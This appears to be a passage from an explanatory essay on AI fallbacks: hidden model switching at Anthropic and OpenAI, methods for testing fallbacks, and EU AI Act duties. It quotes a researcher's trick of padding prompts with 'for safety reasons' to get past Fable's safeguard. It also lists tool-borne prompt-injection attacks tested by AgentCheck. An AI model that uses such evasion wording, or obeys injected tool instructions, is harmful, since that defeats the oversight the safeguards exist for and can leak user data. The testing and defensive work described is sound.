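Anthropic says it charges for the blocked requests in the first row to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This makes attackers pay for the feedback a visible notice gives them. But at Fable 5's launch rate of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 probes of 1,000 tokens each would cost only about $100, which wouldn't deter a rival laboratory. Honest users whose requests set off those classifiers by mistake also pay, although Anthropic says these categories have the fewest false alarms.

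### ChatGPT and emotional conversations

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute nine months earlier. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that conversations showing signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

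Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of their chats. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said the system routed each message separately, each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

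The Decoder described a user's technical review, which found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to the stricter model, not just those showing acute distress. Questions about the chatbot's own persona often went there too. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reported that users could not turn the routing off. One of them complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu of models "basically UI theater".

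OpenAI's routing, unlike Anthropic's hidden limit, was meant to produce a better reply, and a user in distress may well have received one. But someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmer manner could still find the replacement worse. Telling people about a switch only when they ask is also little use to those who don't suspect one.

One reasonable argument for discretion is that a person who has just confided something painful might take a banner about a safety model as a rebuff. A small label showing the model's name beside every reply would avoid this, because it wouldn't single out the sensitive message.

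On 3 October, OpenAI announced that an updated GPT-5 Instant handled these conversations as well as its reasoning model, and began sending them to Instant for faster replies. ChatGPT still named the model only when asked. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so users who had objected to being switched away from it could no longer choose it.

The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with stronger safeguards against hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that security work may go to the older GPT-5.2 if the detection system mistakes the work for an attack. OpenAI was still planning to add notices about this to its Codex products, according to a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on the company's forum. The table compares the four cases.

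| Case | Who or what answered | What users learned at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, hacking and biology | Opus 4.8 | A notice at every switch |
| Fable 5, frontier AI development, original plan | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Nothing in the chat |
| ChatGPT, emotional conversations, September 2025 | A reasoning model or a GPT-5 variant | The model's name, if they asked |
| Codex, suspected hacking, early 2026 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI still planned to add notices |

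### How people react to a notice

Both sides in the June argument relied on anecdotes and hypothetical numbers. In one of the more telling anecdotes, Claude switched a commenter on the essay to Opus 4.8 during a check of the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was so good that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice. This supports the case for notices, but it also suggests that the switch did this user little harm.

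Notices can also change how people write. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher who said that Fable would help as long as the prompt included "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". The researcher was probably half joking, but the remark describes the weakness Anthropic had wanted to avoid. Honest users may learn to disguise their work, which makes them harder to tell apart from attackers.

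The closest experiments described earlier tested other kinds of message. The deferral note helped Bondi's volunteers, and people in the study by Kim, Liao and colleagues did better when the system expressed doubt in the first person. These results suggest that people take more care when they learn that a system is struggling.

A switching notice may have a weaker effect because it names a model without indicating whether the answer is likely to be wrong. Most people don't know how Opus 4.8 compares with Fable on their question. "A less capable model answered this, so check the calculations" would be more informative. Frequency probably matters too, because people who keep seeing the notice on questions like the one about protein may stop reading it before a weaker answer turns out to be wrong.

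## How to test a fallback before it is needed

Most fallbacks run so rarely that a broken one can go unnoticed for months. A company can test whether a fallback works, including whether users notice its warning, before anyone depends on it. The five-step plan below uses the shop chatbot that looks up orders in a database as its main example.

### Step 1: ask each question with and without what it needs

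A *matched pair* is the same question asked twice, once with the fact, image or tool needed to answer it and once without. The shop might ask "Has order 5518 left the warehouse?" with the order in the database, then again after deleting it. The chatbot should answer the first time and decline the second. The tester counts wrong answers in both halves and false abstentions in the first.

The table shows invented results for 100 pairs. The last two rows assume that success on one half of a pair doesn't affect success on the other.

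| Chatbot | Right answers, order present | Correct abstentions, order missing | Questions passed | Pairs passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always declines | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0% |
| Always answers | 80 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Declines half at random | 40 | 50 | 45% | 20% |
| Usually declines when it should | 70 | 90 | 80% | 63% |

As in the Arctic test, a chatbot that always declines passes half of the questions, and here it beats the chatbot that always answers. Marking a pair correct only when both answers are right removes that advantage. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends using roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions and passing a model only if it handles both kinds.

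Where questions don't come in pairs, *precision*, the share of a model's abstentions that were called for, serves a similar purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's ready-to-run version of the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues reports both precision and recall. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.657 and a precision of 0.542, so it abstained on about two thirds of the questions that called for it, but 46 per cent of its abstentions were on questions it should have tried to answer.

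Removing the fact that a test question depends on can be hard. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In a puzzle about Pali, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need that word. But in seven of the puzzles, deleting any single example removed no word that a question needed. Even when the researchers deleted the most important example, three leading models from early 2026 rarely abstained, and some answers were still right. On a Cherokee puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the deletion. The model may have remembered the published puzzle or inferred the missing word from the other examples.

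Testers can avoid the first problem by using facts that no model could have learned, such as invented order numbers. For the second, a person should try to answer the questions in the "unanswerable" half.

An average over all topics can hide the worst results. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that when questions had no right option, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an answer to 17 per cent of them on one reading test and 54 per cent on a medical test. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) examined software that finds clauses in contracts. The software returned text for 45 per cent of 2,938 questions about clauses that the contract didn't contain, but in six categories it did so every time. The three categories that the paper gives as examples all used a fallback setting with the lowest cutoff, which probably explains why the software always returned text.

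### Step 2: choose a threshold from stated costs

The pairs show whether the chatbot can decline, and the next step is to decide how readily it should. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates coverage and selective risk at each possible cutoff. Someone should write down the costs L and c before looking at the results, because it is tempting afterward to pick values that justify the product as it is.

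Here are four points on an imaginary curve for 1,000 questions, with L = 4:

| Coverage | Selective risk | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1% | 380 | −220 |
| 70% | 5% | 525 | 225 |
| 90% | 12% | 360 | 260 |
| 100% | 18% | 100 | 100 |

The best coverage is 70 per cent if the penalty for declining, c, is zero and 90 per cent if it is one point. Going from 70 to 90 per cent coverage adds 200 answers, of which 73 are wrong. A selective risk of 12 per cent can obscure this because it averages the easy questions with the hard ones. The extra answers lower the score by 165 points when c = 0 but raise it by 35 when c = 1, because 200 fewer people go without an answer.

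The comparison should always include a program that declines everything. At a threshold of 0.75, all twelve model versions Moon tested scored below that program. Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent. Raising the threshold should never make a model answer a question it declined at a lower one, yet the least consistent model broke this rule on 40 per cent of the questions.

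The tester should then check the chosen threshold on new questions, since it may fit the first set partly by luck. The tester should also plot a separate curve for each degraded mode.

### Step 3: break the tools on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) traces the practice to research on dependable computing, citing a 1990 paper by Jean Arlat and colleagues. They introduced faults into the hardware of prototypes, including part of a railway signalling system, to check that the protective mechanisms worked, because waiting for natural faults would have taken far too long.

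Netflix later brought the idea to live services. Its program Chaos Monkey switched off servers at random during working hours, when engineers were around to fix whatever broke. Because any server could go down on any weekday, engineers had a strong reason to build software that could run without it. The practice became known as *chaos engineering*.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) applies fault injection to AI agents. Its program first runs a task with every tool working and saves the tools' replies. It then repeats the task with one reply altered, so any change in the result should come from that alteration. In a third run, it keeps the same fault and applies a possible fix.

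AgentCheck covers 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each. The table gives the average pass rate across five agents built on four models.

| Family | Faults | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool failures | Timeout; server error; permission denied; renamed or missing field | 92% |
| Bad data with no error | Out-of-date value; conflicting values; answer to another question; empty result | 47.5% |
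| Attacks through a tool | Hidden instruction; poisoned tool description; false claim; order to send user data elsewhere | 92% |

The best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4 Pro, passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, and the weakest, which used Llama 3.3, passed 77. All five did worst on bad data. In one scenario the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year attached. Three agents presented the 2011 figure as current, and the other two gave a recent figure of about 1.43 billion.

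A test plan therefore needs many faults that look like successful results, such as the half-empty table that an agent added up correctly in an earlier experiment. For the shop, these could include yesterday's delivery status, another customer's order, or an empty list from a database that is still starting up.

AgentCheck's third run is useful because a fix for one fault may not help with another. Automatic retries raised the Llama agent's pass rate on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but its pass rate on stale data fell from four in ten to three. With all the fixes on together, the agent passed only six of the ten timeout tests, so combinations of fixes need testing too.

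Retries also appeared to solve permission errors, but this result is probably misleading. AgentCheck alters only one reply, so a retry gets the normal one. A real user without permission would usually be refused again. Mazumder and Lia also tested only one fault at a time, and none of their models was close to the current frontier.

ReliabilityBench adds repeated runs and reworded requests to the test. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Gupta ran 1,280 trials on 20 tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight. The agents used two models that are now several generations old. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received reworded requests with distracting details and corrections, its success rate fell from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent.

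Gupta also concludes that rate limits, which reject requests that come too fast, do more damage than timeouts or partial data. The evidence for this is thin. Out of 80 trials for each type of fault, agents succeeded in 75 with rate limits, 77 with a mixture of faults and 79 with timeouts.

The benchmark's scoring method is worth copying. Software checks the final state, for example whether the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name, regardless of how convincing the agent sounds. This check doesn't cover what the agent tells the passenger, so the tester should review the message as well.

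### Step 4: make many requests fail at once

A *load drill* makes many requests fail at once for the same reason. It can reveal problems that testing one request at a time would miss, such as the queue for remote help that formed among driverless cars in the San Francisco blackout. The shop could disconnect the order database while 2,000 simulated customers ask about deliveries, and have some of them retry every few seconds, as real customers do.

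A test may reveal that the fallback depends on the thing that failed. If the order database is down and the help desk's staff use the same database, transferring customers to them only lengthens the queue.

The drill has to last long enough for the queue to cause long waits. If the help desk can handle 120 cases an hour and receives 180, a customer who arrives ten minutes into the drill waits five minutes, while one who arrives two hours in waits an hour.

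The team should record when someone noticed the backlog, who had the authority to shed load, and how long recovery took after the database came back. They should run the first drill during a quiet hour and have a quick way to stop it, because real customers will be using the help desk at the same time. Nobody should practise on a live crisis line or emergency hotline without its managers' agreement.

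A log entry that reads "Transferred to an agent" shows only that the software sent something. The tester has to follow each simulated case until a person has resolved it. Suppose that of 200 transfers, 190 open a case, staff read 160 of those within a day, and 130 customers get a correct answer. The transfer rate is then 95 per cent, but the fallback has worked for only 65 per cent of customers. Counting closed cases can also mislead, since Gupta found that support agents sometimes closed tickets they should have escalated.

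### Step 5: keep testing and log every fallback

A fallback that passed its tests may fail after a change to the model, the prompt or a database. The shop should repeat the first three steps after each change, and regularly send some matched pairs through the same servers and settings that customers use. Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the decline in Claude's answers in 2025, and the company's remedy included continuous tests on its live systems.

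For every fallback, the log should record:

- the time and the trigger;
- which fact, image or tool was missing;
- the model and its settings;
- the exact message that the user saw;
- the case number and how the case ended.

A sudden rise or fall in fallbacks should set off an alert, because a rise suggests that something has broken and a fall may mean the trigger has stopped working. Failures that don't trigger a fallback won't appear in the fallback log, so someone also has to check a random sample of ordinary answers against the original data. Since the log will contain personal information, the company needs to set a date for deleting it.

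### How many tests are enough

A fallback can pass every trial and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. So 300 trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. The limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, which means that ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. AgentCheck uses ten scenarios per fault, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent.

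The trials must also be independent. Asking one question in 300 different wordings is closer to running one trial than 300. The contract study accounted for this by resampling whole contracts instead of single questions to calculate its margin of error, and Wilcox and colleagues kept all six answers to each Arctic question together.

Comparing two versions takes more questions than people tend to expect. Suppose an update lowers accuracy from 80 to 77 per cent. The tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall (the test's *power*) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own random sample, the number of questions per version is about

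7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900.

(The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate.)

The test usually needs far fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the measured difference. If *d* is the share of questions on which only one version is right, the number needed is about 7.85 × d ÷ 0.03². For an update that breaks 6 per cent of answers and fixes 3 per cent, *d* is 0.09 and about 790 questions are enough. McNemar's test, which Majmudar and Filatova used on their puzzles, is the standard method for this kind of comparison.

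Repeated testing creates false alarms. A daily test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will report about 18 changes a year that never happened, half of them improvements. Testing many models at once has the same effect. In the Arctic study, the rise in Gemini 3.8 Flash's abstention rate had a p-value of 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large 3.7 per cent of the time. That would count as significant if Wilcox and colleagues had tested only one model, but correcting for all eight raised the p-value to 0.187.

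### When a model marks the answers

Reading thousands of replies takes a long time, so testers often have a language model judge them. Such a judge can be very accurate on simple decisions. Moon's main judge agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1 per cent of 240 replies, compared with 83.8 per cent for a program that looked for set phrases and matching answers. Replacing the judge with the program changed the results of two of Moon's seven main hypothesis tests.

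Judges do worse when the decision requires reasoning. Majmudar and Filatova gave three models the original puzzles, the answer keys and the damaged versions, and asked whether the damaged versions could still be solved. Forty-six puzzles had lost a necessary word, and the models identified between 50 and 72 per cent of them as unsolvable. Some of the others may still have been solvable, since the researchers' definition of a necessary word was crude.

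Small error rates also distort the results when failures are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers are silent failures, and the judge catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of good answers. It will then report a failure rate of 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true one. If people have checked enough of the judge's decisions to measure its errors, the tester can correct the figure:

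true rate = (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

The correction works only if the judge makes the same errors on the new answers. Updating the judge can change the score even if the chatbot hasn't changed, so the tester should use a fixed version of the judge and re-mark old answers whenever that version has to be replaced.

People disagree too, and Mazumder and Lia's judge agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers still use fixed rules for the main verdict and treat the judge's labels as extra information, because the judge sometimes labeled an agent as having passed on bad data when it had not. It seems right for software to check anything it can look up, such as whether a case exists, and for the judge to handle only questions of wording, such as whether a reply expressed doubt.

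### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires *high-risk* systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and companies must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. High-risk systems include software used in hiring and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Companies may make these systems robust through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

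The word "may" makes such a plan one option among several. The article also sets no maximum failure rate and requires no particular test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that other articles are more specific. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state", where appropriate and proportionate. The system must also be able to log events automatically, and its provider must normally keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

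None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

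One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards for how to comply. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.
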